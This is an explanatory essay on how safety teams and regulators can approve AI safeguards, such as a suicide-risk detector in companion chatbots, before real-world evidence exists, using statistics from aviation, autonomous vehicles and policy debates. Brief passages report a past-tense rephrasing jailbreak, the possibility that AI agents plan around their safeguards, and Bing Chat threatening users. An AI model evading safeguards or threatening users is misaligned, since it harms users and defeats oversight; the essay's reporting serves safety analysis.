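# Approving AI safeguards before deployment data exists

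## Why approval has to come before the evidence

In AI safety, a safeguard is a technique added to an AI system, or to the way people use it, to reduce harm. Some authors call it a "safety intervention." Examples include filters that block dangerous requests, age checks, and monitors that track a system while it runs. Before a safeguard reaches the public, a company's safety team, a regulator, or a legislature has to decide to allow or require it.

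Decision-makers want to know whether a safeguard reduces harm among the people who will live with it. For many safeguards, only use among those people can show this, and that use requires approval. A strict rule of "no approval without evidence that it works in practice" would therefore keep such safeguards out of use for good. Instead, decision-makers accept weaker evidence, such as test results, or let a limited number of people have the safeguard first and look at what happens. It is harder to decide how weak the evidence can be and how limited the first use should be, and the answers depend on what exactly the evidence is missing.

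### A detector in a companion chatbot

A companion chatbot is built for ongoing personal conversation, and some users come to treat it as a friend or partner. Suppose its operator wants to add a second, smaller AI model, called a detector, that reads each conversation as it unfolds and shows the user contact details for a crisis service when it finds signs of suicidal thinking.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, runs one such detector on Claude.ai. A classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) checks active conversations, and a banner appears when it finds a reason for concern. The banner may show helplines staffed by trained people, or what Anthropic calls a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through suicidal thoughts. Anthropic deliberately made the scope broad, and also wants the system to respond to fiction with suicide as a major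 theme and to users who ask how to help someone else in distress.

Even a banner can do harm, so it needs real approval. The detector has to read intimate conversations to work, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* raises the possibility that operators will process and keep sensitive mental health information. False alarms interrupt people who are not in danger. Some users may stop confiding in the chatbot, which could be good or bad for them. These harms are probably small compared with saving a life, but they mean that a detector that saves nobody leaves its users slightly worse off.

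*Efficacy* is whether a safeguard works under test conditions. To measure the detector's efficacy, the operator could collect a thousand conversations, ask clinicians which contain signs of suicidal thinking, and count how often the detector agrees with them. *Effectiveness* is whether the safeguard reduces harm in ordinary use, which for the detector means that fewer users hurt themselves than would have without it. *Deployment data* are observations of a safeguard operating on real users or real tasks, rather than in tests. Establishing effectiveness requires deployment data, but a company can have plenty of such data and still know little about whether its safeguard reduces harm.

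OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how that happens. The company had retrained ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users in distress. In an efficacy test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader judged the new model compliant with the company's desired behaviour 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. From deployment data, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of the desired behaviour had become 65% less frequent in live traffic. Both figures measure the quality of replies, not whether users came to less harm. The standard for a good reply is also somewhat subjective, since the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

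A compliant reply is a *surrogate outcome*, something that researchers measure in place of the harm itself. For the detector, the natural surrogate is a correct detection. For a correct detection to prevent a death, the user still has to read the message, contact the service, get through to someone and come away safer. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that the family of a 36-year-old Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025 sued Google over his relationship with its Gemini chatbot, and that Google responded that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. In a tally of referrals, that would count as a success. His death does not prove that referrals are useless, however. When someone sees such a message and lives, researchers cannot tell from the chat log what would have happened without it.

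### Why tests leave a gap

Better tests would narrow the distance between efficacy and effectiveness, but three things keep them from closing it.

Approval has to come before the evidence partly because the harm is rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. A pilot with 1,000 ordinary users would therefore include one or two such people in a given week, and deaths are much rarer than such conversations. Comparing deaths with and without the detector would require far more users than a laboratory can recruit.

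Because users at risk are rare, test results can also overstate how often a detector's alarms will be right after release. A detector might catch 90% of users at risk and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. In a test with 1,000 people from each group, it would raise 910 alarms, of which 900 would be right. Among a million users, about 1,500 would be at risk at the prevalence OpenAI reports. The same detector would find 1,350 of them but also flag nearly 10,000 people who are not at risk, so only about one alarm in eight would be right. The operator then has to decide whether users will still take the message seriously when most of those who see it did not need it.

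Another cause is that people respond to the safeguard. A user who learns which phrases bring up the banner, and finds it cold or embarrassing, can choose other phrases. Test conversations from before the release cannot show this reaction, however many there are, because their writers had no safeguard to react to. With safeguards against deliberate misuse, the reaction is hostile and quick. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, cites research in which people got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. The AI system itself may also work against its safeguards. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, a United Nations scientific panel has left open whether today's safeguards will hold once AI agents, systems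 that act on their own over many steps, can understand them and plan around them.

Finally, tests differ from real use. The easiest test to build has a single message and a single reply. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time to single messages that carried clear risk, but 86% of the time in conversations of several turns. For the smaller Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 98.7% and 78%. (These scores are for the models' own replies. Anthropic does not give comparable ones for the classifier behind its banner.) The two tests differ in more than length, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone, but it is consistent with what OpenAI had already seen in ChatGPT. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long exchanges. ChatGPT might point to a hotline at the first mention of suicide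 and, many messages later, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI added that its classifiers sometimes underestimate how serious a message is.

Companion chatbots are made for long conversations, so a detector's score on single messages is less relevant than its performance over a whole conversation. The operator should run longer tests, but someone still has to guess in advance what users will do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that evaluation conditions will never perfectly match those of actual use.

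### Three decisions that look like one

"Should we approve the detector?" can mean at least three things, and evidence that is ample for answering one may be far too little for answering another.

The most modest decision is whether to *permit* the safeguard. The chatbot is already in use, and the operator asks to switch on the detector. If the detector is useless, users are roughly where they were, apart from the loss of privacy and the false alarms. The person deciding needs some reason to think that the benefit outweighs those harms, but does not need to know by how much.

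A legislature that *requires* the safeguard goes further, because it imposes the detector on operators who never tested it and on users unlike those in any test. Bengio and colleagues note that safeguards can fail when people write in a language that is uncommon in a model's training data. A mandate is also slow to undo and can lock in one technique while better ones appear. Legislators have gone ahead anyway: *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve American states with laws on companion chatbots, three already in force and the rest due to take effect in 2027, with crisis-intervention protocols among the common themes.

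The third decision is whether to permit *a risky AI system because the safeguard is there*, so the case for permitting it depends entirely on the safeguard. Suppose a chatbot would cause 100 serious injuries a year without the detector, and tests suggest the detector would prevent 90 of them, but it actually prevents 50. If the chatbot was already on the market, adding the detector was still a good decision because it cut injuries from 100 to 50. If a regulator had kept the chatbot off the market and then allowed it because of the detector, the regulator expected 10 injuries a year and got 50, all of which it would have prevented by continuing to keep the chatbot out. If the detector does nothing, the operator who added it to an existing product has wasted some effort, while the regulator who approved the chatbot because of it has allowed 100 injuries a year.

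This is why permission for the risky system needs the strongest evidence. That permission depends on how large the detector's effect is, whereas permission for the detector alone depends mostly on whether it helps or harms. If the effect is too small, approving the system adds harm that refusal would have avoided. The greater the possible harm, the more evidence the decision needs. A system that could do only trivial damage needs little proof that its safeguards work, whoever is deciding. At the other extreme, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released AI models in 2025 with additional safeguards when their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those were decisions of the third kind, with about the worst possible harm at stake, and the same experts describe the evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice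 as limited. They also find no established way to check before a release whether a developer is right that the remaining risk is acceptable.

One statute can involve more than one of these decisions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) bars operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide-related content, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The protocol is both a required safeguard and a condition for running the chatbot. A legislator who would otherwise have voted to keep such products from the public, but accepted them because of the protocol, has therefore made the third decision too, perhaps without noticing. Starting in July 2027, operators must send the state annual reports that contain only the number of referrals they issued in the previous calendar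 year and a description of their protocols. These reports will give California deployment data on a surrogate outcome, the number of referrals, but won't show whether anyone was safer.

### Two ways to be wrong

Someone deciding without deployment data can approve a safeguard that fails or delay one that works. Demanding more evidence makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. Approving a detector that doesn't work brings its drawbacks without any benefit and, worse, may persuade the operator and the public that they have dealt with the problem. Delaying one that works means that people who would have called a crisis service never see its number.

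People harmed by an unprotected chatbot are much easier to identify than users whom a mediocre detector missed or who learned to talk around it. NPR found at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harms from chatbots, many of them involving children. This uneven pressure probably leads legislators to favour early approval of anything that looks like protection. That may well be right for a cheap banner, but it is a poor approach when a system's release depends on the safeguard.

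Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem for AI policy in general and call it the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about new risks and ways to reduce them comes slowly. Policymakers who act early may adopt and entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to these risks. Bengio and colleagues do not say which error is worse, and their report makes no policy recommendations. How much evidence should come before regulation is still disputed.

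The problem is harder for safeguards than that description suggests. If evidence is merely slow, waiting eventually produces it, though things may go wrong in the meantime. Waiting helps much less with the detector. Ten years of it would produce better tests and more knowledge of chatbots without detectors, but no observations of how users behave with the detector on, because those require switching it on for at least some users.

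Some lawmakers have begun to treat producing evidence as a purpose of legislation in itself. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer and colleagues restate the dilemma and present California's Senate Bill 53, a separate law on the most advanced AI models, as an attempt to ease it. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies can check their claims. Such a law can bring out what companies already know about the safeguards they run, but they have only test results to disclose for a safeguard that nobody has switched on yet.

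## Stating the claim and working out how much data would prove it

"The detector works" could mean that it flags the right conversations, that people call the number on the banner, or that fewer users die. Testing these claims takes very different amounts of data. Clinicians can check the flags on a few hundred conversations within days, while detecting a difference in deaths may require millions of users.

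### From "it works" to a testable claim

A testable claim specifies whom it covers, what the alternative to the safeguard is, which outcome counts, how large an effect to look for, over what period, and how sure the decision-maker wants to be. For the detector, it might go like this:

> Among adults in the United States who use the chatbot at least weekly, switching on the detector reduces suicide deaths by 20% over one year, compared with the same chatbot without the detector. The study should have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size, and at most a 5% chance of finding a difference if the detector does nothing.

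Changing any part of the claim changes the evidence needed to prove it. A banner can add less to a chatbot that already mentions a hotline in its replies than to one that ignores the subject. The period the claim covers also matters, because users may read the banner in the first month and ignore it by the tenth.

The size of the effect that must be shown depends on the decision. Any reduction may justify adding the detector to a chatbot already on the market, but only a large reduction would justify allowing a dangerous chatbot onto the market because it has the detector. Showing that the reduction is large usually takes more data than showing that there is one.

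### How long a clean record has to be

Some claims are about failures that should almost never happen. Suppose the operator wants to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 banners send the user to a phone line that no longer works. If it finds no failures, how many banners does it have to check?

Call the failure rate *p*, and assume that each banner works or fails independently of the others. One banner works with probability 1 − p, and n banners in a row all work with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record counts against a high failure rate because a system that often failed would probably have spoiled it. For 95% confidence, the record must be so long that a system with failure rate p would produce it at most 5% of the time:

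(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of the fraction is about −3 and, when p is small, the bottom is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p. For a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 banners without a failure. If it allows for one failure, it needs about 47,000.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the limit, a clean record of this length would turn up no more than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit, because that chance also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

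The assumption of independence can fail badly. When a helpline in one state closes, every banner there fails at once, and 30,000 good banners from other states are no evidence about that failure. The rule also assumes that nothing changes. Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* lists this as a weakness of such models, since manufacturers keep updating their systems and the surroundings change too.

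The operator also has to decide what counts as a use. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) suggest using a failure rate over time for systems that actively control a dangerous process. For a protective system that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, they suggest using the probability of failure each time it has to act. The detector is a protective system, so if the failure is missing a person at risk, only people at risk count towards the 30,000. At the prevalence OpenAI reports, finding that many in a week would take about 20 million weekly users, and someone would have to read unflagged conversations to discover the misses.

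The rule applies to records with no failures, which matter when failures are supposed to be extremely rare. An operator doesn't need it for a detector that misses one person in ten. That detector has a 96% chance of missing at least one of the first 30 people, and the operator can estimate its miss rate from a modest sample.

### 275 million miles without a death

Autonomous vehicles are the best-known case. In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far such vehicles would have to drive to show that they kill no more often than human drivers. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the vehicles would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that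 distance.

That is a minimum, since it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Success would show only that the cars are no worse than the average human driver, an average that includes drunk drivers. Testing for a more common outcome takes far fewer miles. For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths, the same calculation gives 3.9 million miles, or two months for the same fleet.

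The blog Driverless Future objects that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, which gives 291 million miles. The objection is sound, because several deaths in one crash are not independent events, but it changes the required mileage by only about 6%.

Driving 275 million miles no longer looks impossible. IIHS, an American road-safety institute, cites figures from the driverless-car company Waymo that add up to about 39 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. At that pace, the full distance would take about seven years, or less if the fleet grew. But Waymo drove those miles on public roads, where other people's lives were already at risk. Kalra and Paddock had asked whether a company could prove its cars safe before releasing them to consumers, and they concluded that it could not do so for deaths.

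### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers had this problem long before driverless cars. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) recounts that American and European aviation rules set a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how such a limit is derived. If all of an aircraft's systems together may cause one accident in 10 million hours, and about 100 different failures could each cause an accident, then each failure may occur only once in a billion hours.

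Littlewood and Strigini estimate that even at the target rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the target is not excessive. By the rule of three, using a clean record to prove that the target has been met would take 3 billion hours, or more than 340 years of continuous flight by all 1,000 aircraft.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testers would wait to see a single failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, the expected wait is over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies because the equipment is so expensive.

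Software improves during testing as engineers fix the faults they find, but it improves more and more slowly, which limits how far the improvement can be extrapolated. Engineers find and remove the frequent faults early, leaving the ones that rarely show up. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Fixing a fault can also introduce a new one, and only more testing can reveal that.

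Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the chance that a system with no failures so far will keep running without one, for someone who starts with no knowledge of the system. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another t₀ hours, and a 95% chance of surviving only about another t₀/19 hours. Strong evidence from before the test can extend these periods, but that evidence needs its own justification.

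Software can be highly reliable even if engineers can't prove it before the software is used. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in 1990. Engineers learned how reliable the switches were by observing many copies in use.

Bishop and colleagues explain that, for design faults in software, Western civil aviation regulators accept evidence that developers followed approved practices instead of asking for statistical proof. Whether this is reasonable is still disputed. Looking back at their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report that some people cite it to defend this approach, on the grounds that regulators cannot demand the impossible. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, because good practice does not guarantee an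 extremely reliable result and there is little hard evidence of how much it helps. They would prefer regulators to admit that confidence is limited. One option is to set a less demanding requirement for the early life of a system and defend it openly as a political judgement about acceptable risk.

Their position seems the better one for AI safeguards. Aviation at least has mature methods for checking conventional software, though Bishop and colleagues warn that machine learning undermines them. A checklist of good practice for building a detector would be based on much less experience. But how much anyone can prove depends on the system and the available evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that readers often wrongly attribute to them a single limit for every system.

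The detector may help a great deal even if it misses one in ten users at risk, because without it nobody would be watching for them. It therefore doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion. But it is hard to show that the detector changes a rare outcome at all.

### Comparing users with and without the detector

To find out whether the detector saves lives, the operator has to compare deaths in two groups of users, one with the detector and one without. Suppose 14 in every 100,000 users would die by suicide in a year without it. A *person-year* is one person followed for one year, so the rate is 14 per 100,000 person-years. If the detector cuts deaths by 20%, the rate in the group with the detector is 11.2.

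Chance alone will make the observed rates in the two groups differ. For rare, independent events, the variance of a count is about equal to its expected value. If each group has T person-years of data and the true rates are r₁ and r₂, the variance of the difference between the observed rates is therefore about (r₁ + r₂)/T. To be detected reliably, the true difference has to be large compared with the square root of that variance.

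How large depends on the two errors the study may make. A 5% limit on wrongly finding a difference puts the threshold 1.96 standard deviations from zero. *Power* is the chance that the study detects an effect of the stated size, and for 80% power the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard deviations beyond the threshold. Setting the true difference equal to 2.8 standard deviations and solving for T gives:

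T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

At rates of 14 and 11.2 deaths per 100,000 person-years, T is about 2.5 million person-years in each group, or 5 million in total. The operator would expect about 353 deaths without the detector and 283 with it. A pilot with 1,000 users across both groups would take 5,000 years to collect that much data.

The effect appears squared in the bottom of the formula, so smaller effects quickly become very expensive:

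| Reduction in deaths | Person-years in each group | Expected deaths without the detector | Expected deaths with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 340,000 | 47 | 24 |
| 20% | 2.5 million | 353 | 283 |
| 10% | 10.7 million | 1,491 | 1,342 |
| 5% | 43.7 million | 6,122 | 5,816 |

A 20% reduction is probably optimistic. Suppose half of the users who would otherwise die mention suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, the detector flags 90% of those users, and the banner saves one in ten of the people it reaches. Each of these guesses seems fair or generous, but together they imply only a 4.5% reduction in deaths. The study would then need about 54 million person-years in each group.

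The rate of 14 is also an assumption. It roughly matches the American population, but chatbot users may differ. People in distress may be more likely to seek out a companion chatbot, which would raise the rate. A service popular with teenagers might have a lower rate, since adults die by suicide more often. Doubling the rate halves the person-years needed, so an operator should check the figure for its own users before planning. That is hard because the chatbot's logs look the same whether a user has died or lost interest.

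Kalra and Paddock found the same problem with autonomous vehicles, which would have to drive 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence and 80% power, that they cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. That is forty times the distance needed for a clean record. Showing a 5% reduction would take 215 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's model, and similar models from Mobileye and Volvo, for using the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The detector formula also uses that distribution, but it is a reasonable approximation for a 20% reduction because each group has hundreds of deaths. It is rougher for a 50% reduction, where one group has 24 deaths.

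Even a successful study would leave the size of the effect uncertain. If the operator ran the trial with 2.5 million person-years in each group and observed a 20% reduction in deaths, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to just over 30%. That is enough to justify keeping the banner, but not enough for a regulator who approved the chatbot expecting the detector to prevent a fifth of the deaths.

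Only a service with millions of users could collect this much evidence, and it would need the detector switched on for many of them. Any decision made before then has to be based on events that are more common than deaths.

### What an operator can measure sooner

In vehicle safety, people distinguish *lagging indicators* from *leading indicators*. As Bishop and colleagues define them, lagging indicators measure the safety of actual operation, such as the number and severity of accidents. Leading indicators are indirect signs of how safe the vehicle will be, such as near misses or the quality of the development process. For the detector, deaths and suicide attempts are lagging indicators. The leading indicators include the share of at-risk conversations it flags, the number of users who open the crisis service's page, and the number who get through to someone.

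Leading indicators provide data sooner because they count more common events. Before release, the operator could estimate what share of conversations would be flagged, and within days of switching on the banner, it could estimate clicks. But the further an indicator is from the harm, the more easily it can improve while the harm stays the same.

Disengagements, in which control passes from an autonomous vehicle to its human driver, show how this can happen. Their number may fall because the car has improved, but also because drivers have come to trust the car and take over less often than they should, or because the company has moved its tests to easier roads. Zhao and colleagues find the trend useful for planning but argue against basing safety decisions directly on it.

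The count of referrals that California will collect from chatbot operators has a similar weakness. The detector from the earlier example, with its 90% catch rate and 1% false alarms, shows about 11,300 banners among a million users. If the operator makes it more sensitive, so that it catches 95% but wrongly flags 3%, it shows about 31,400 banners but reaches only 75 more of the 1,500 people at risk. About one banner in 22 then goes to someone who needs it, down from about one in eight. If users learn to ignore the banner as a result, the referral count could rise while fewer people get help.

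An indicator can also improve because the safeguard has made the problem harder to detect. If users learn to avoid wording that triggers the detector, the operator will see fewer conversations with signs of suicidal thinking and could easily conclude that its users are doing better.

Measuring something closer to the harm avoids some of these mistakes. The number of calls that reach a counsellor is better evidence than the number of banners shown, because an ignored banner doesn't lead to a call. But call counts can still mislead, since some callers would have found the phone number anyway and others may not benefit from the call. Learning how many lives a thousand extra calls save requires comparing calls with deaths, which again takes a very large number of people. The first operator to switch on a detector has to take that estimate from research on other services, or assume one.

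## Deciding how much to demand before release

An operator can't show that its detector saves lives until millions of people have used it. Before release, whoever approves the detector can still ask for evidence such as longer tests, a review by outside clinicians, or a pilot with a few thousand users. Each of these takes time, and most users go without the detector in the meantime. How much evidence to ask for depends on how much harm the delay does and on what happens if the decision is wrong.

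### What should raise or lower the bar

Delaying a safeguard does more harm when people are already exposed to the danger. If a chatbot that causes 100 serious injuries a year is on the market, and a detector would prevent 50 of them, each month of further testing allows about four preventable injuries. If a regulator is still keeping the chatbot off the market, the same month of testing leads to no injuries, though people miss the chatbot's benefits. Urgency is therefore a strong argument for adding a safeguard to an existing product, but a weak one for releasing a new product because it has a safeguard.

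The harm that a failed safeguard could do matters just as much. A useless banner is mostly a nuisance. But suppose the detector alerted the police, who then went to the user's home. In the earlier example, it raised about seven false alarms for every correct one, and some of the mistaken visits would frighten or endanger people who had been in no danger. The operator would need much better evidence for that version, even though the same software reads the conversations.

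Mistakes also do less harm when someone can undo them. An operator can switch off a banner in minutes, but it can't restore the privacy of conversations that the detector has already read, and a law takes much longer to repeal. Even so, in a preliminary draft titled *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2024) suggests, as a possibility for further research, that rules for AI may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. If he is right, governments can introduce them step by step and keep what economists call option value, the benefit of being able to choose again once they know more. This argument is most convincing where a mistake does limited damage before anyone corrects it.

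A release that will produce useful evidence should have to meet a lower bar than one that won't. If the operator switches on the detector for everyone at once and counts banners, it will learn little because it will have no users without the detector for comparison. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose judging every AI policy by its effect on evidence gathering as well as its benefits and risks. Other operators can use a trial's results without paying for it, so a company that considers only its own interests will probably run too few trials.

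Finally, how much to demand depends on who bears the risk. Most of the detector's false alarms reach people who were never at risk, while the benefit goes to a much smaller group. Some users are children, who can't give meaningful consent. If an AI system might help someone build a weapon, the possible victims include people who have never used it. A company that wants to release a product is poorly placed to decide how much risk these people should accept, and the case for an outside decision-maker with stricter requirements is strongest in these situations.

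### A pilot or a full release

These considerations often conflict, and simple arithmetic can show which of them determines the better choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator wants to prevent as much harm as possible over 24 months and can either switch on a safeguard for everyone now or first run a three-month pilot on 5% of users. Tests suggest a 60% chance that the safeguard works. When everyone has it, it averts 100 units of harm a month if it works and adds 80 if it doesn't. Assume that under either plan the operator learns whether it works by the end of the third month, and never extends a failed pilot.

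Start with full release, and assume that the operator always withdraws a safeguard that has failed:

- If the safeguard works, it averts 24 × 100 = 2,400 units.
- If it fails, it adds 3 × 80 = 240 units before the operator withdraws it.
- The expected benefit is 0.6 × 2,400 − 0.4 × 240 = 1,344 units.

During the pilot, the monthly effects are only 5% as large:

- If the safeguard works, it averts 3 × 5 = 15 units during the pilot and 21 × 100 = 2,100 afterwards, or 2,115 in total.
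- If it fails, it adds 3 × 4 = 12 units.
- The expected benefit is 0.6 × 2,115 − 0.4 × 12, or about 1,264 units.

Full release is better by about 80 units, all from the first three months, when it gives the safeguard to the other 95% of users. The safeguard's average net benefit is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 units a month, so giving it to 95% of users for three months adds 28 × 0.95 × 3, or about 80 units.

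This result depends on the operator withdrawing a failed safeguard. Call the chance that it does so *w*. If it doesn't, the safeguard goes on adding 80 units a month for the remaining 21 months, or 1,680 units. The expected benefit of full release then becomes:

1,344 − 0.4 × 1,680 × (1 − w) = 1,344 − 672 × (1 − w)

This is more than the pilot's 1,264 only if the chance of withdrawal, w, exceeds about 88%. Refusing the safeguard yields zero, which is worse than either plan, since even a full release that nobody would ever reverse has an expected benefit of 672 units.

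A chance of 88% is a lot to assume. A company that turns off a suicide safeguard has to explain the decision to the public, and perhaps to a court if a user later dies. The results may be ambiguous enough for the safeguard's supporters to ask for more time, or nobody may finish the study. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a review of drugs that American regulators approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. By contrast, an operator can end a failed pilot by not extending it.

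How much the chance of withdrawal matters depends on how much harm a failed safeguard does. The table changes that number and leaves everything else as it was:

| Harm added each month if the safeguard fails | Full release, if failure always leads to withdrawal | Pilot | Chance of withdrawal needed for full release to be better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,428 | 1,268 | None |
| 20 | 1,416 | 1,268 | 12% |
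| 40 | 1,392 | 1,267 | 63% |
| 80 | 1,344 | 1,264 | 88% |
| 200 | 1,200 | 1,257 | Pilot is always better |

The banner probably belongs near the top of the table, where the operator loses more by waiting than it risks by releasing. The version that calls the police belongs further down. Above 150 units, the pilot is better even if the operator is certain to withdraw a failed safeguard, because the safeguard is expected to do more harm than good until someone learns whether it works.

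The example favours the pilot by assuming that a test on 5% of users would show whether the safeguard works as quickly as a test on all of them. If the pilot needed six months and full release still needed three, the pilot's expected benefit would fall to about 1,088 units, and full release would be better whenever the chance of withdrawal exceeded 62%. Deaths would be too rare to compare in that time under either plan, so "works" would have to be defined by a more common outcome, such as calls that reach a counsellor.

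A pilot with 5% of users limits harm only if the harm grows with the number of users. If one person in the pilot could use the AI system to start an epidemic, excluding the other 95% of users would reduce the harm by much less than 95%.

For the detector, an operator can base the 60% estimate on tests and on experience with similar services. For a safeguard against a kind of attack that has never happened, such an estimate may be little more than a guess. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) points out that when evidence is scarce, policymakers can ask experts for more than a probability. One way to rely less on the guess is to calculate the probability at which the decision would change. With 80 units of monthly harm and certain withdrawal if the safeguard fails, full release beats the pilot whenever the safeguard has more than a 44% chance of working. People who put that chance anywhere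 from 50% to 90% can therefore agree on full release, provided they trust the operator to carry out the withdrawal.

### How much evidence should come before a rule

Legislators also disagree about how much evidence a new rule needs. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost and ignored whether they were used in high-risk settings. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might become just as dangerous. He thought a California law may well be warranted, but that it had to be "based on empirical evidence and science."

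Newsom agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the state should not wait for a disaster before acting, and he wanted rules based on an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He also warned that the veto left companies that are building extremely powerful technology with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

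Narayanan and Kapoor make a more systematic case for caution about restrictive rules. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI rest on neither a record of similar events nor a dependable theory. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median especially skilled forecaster put it at 0.38%. A good record on other questions doesn't show which group to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than a perfect forecaster.

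Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could not reasonably reject, so the burden of evidence falls on whoever wants the restriction. They favour policies that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they believe are likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader also asked for policies that would help if the risk is high. Both points seem right, and they weaken the case against restrictions more than the case against relying on the forecasts.

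*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects to a high standard of evidence for a different reason. It argues that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies decide what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers study what they can measure easily, often with money from the companies that a rule would affect. An unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. By the formula for clean records, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%, with 95% confidence.

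Casper and colleagues add that industries such as tobacco and fossil fuels have delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. That history is a good reason to check who is asking for more evidence and why, but it doesn't show that any particular AI rule would work.

The most useful contribution from Casper and colleagues is a distinction between substantive regulation, which governs what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on releasing certain models would be substantive, while a duty to register a model or report serious incidents would concern process. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they think it makes process rules more urgent because those rules produce the missing information. Their 15 proposals include independent risk assessments, reports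 on how systems perform after release and protection for whistleblowers. They answer the objection that this is too burdensome by saying that leading companies have already promised some of the most demanding measures. They also argue that it would lead to stricter rules later only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors fall between these positions. They want strong evidence of risk before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse, but they also want policy to generate evidence through more testing, incident reporting, monitoring and research on risks. They call for a plan, made in advance, for how policy should respond to possible discoveries about AI. Casper and colleagues criticise the article for leaving the role of regulators unclear.

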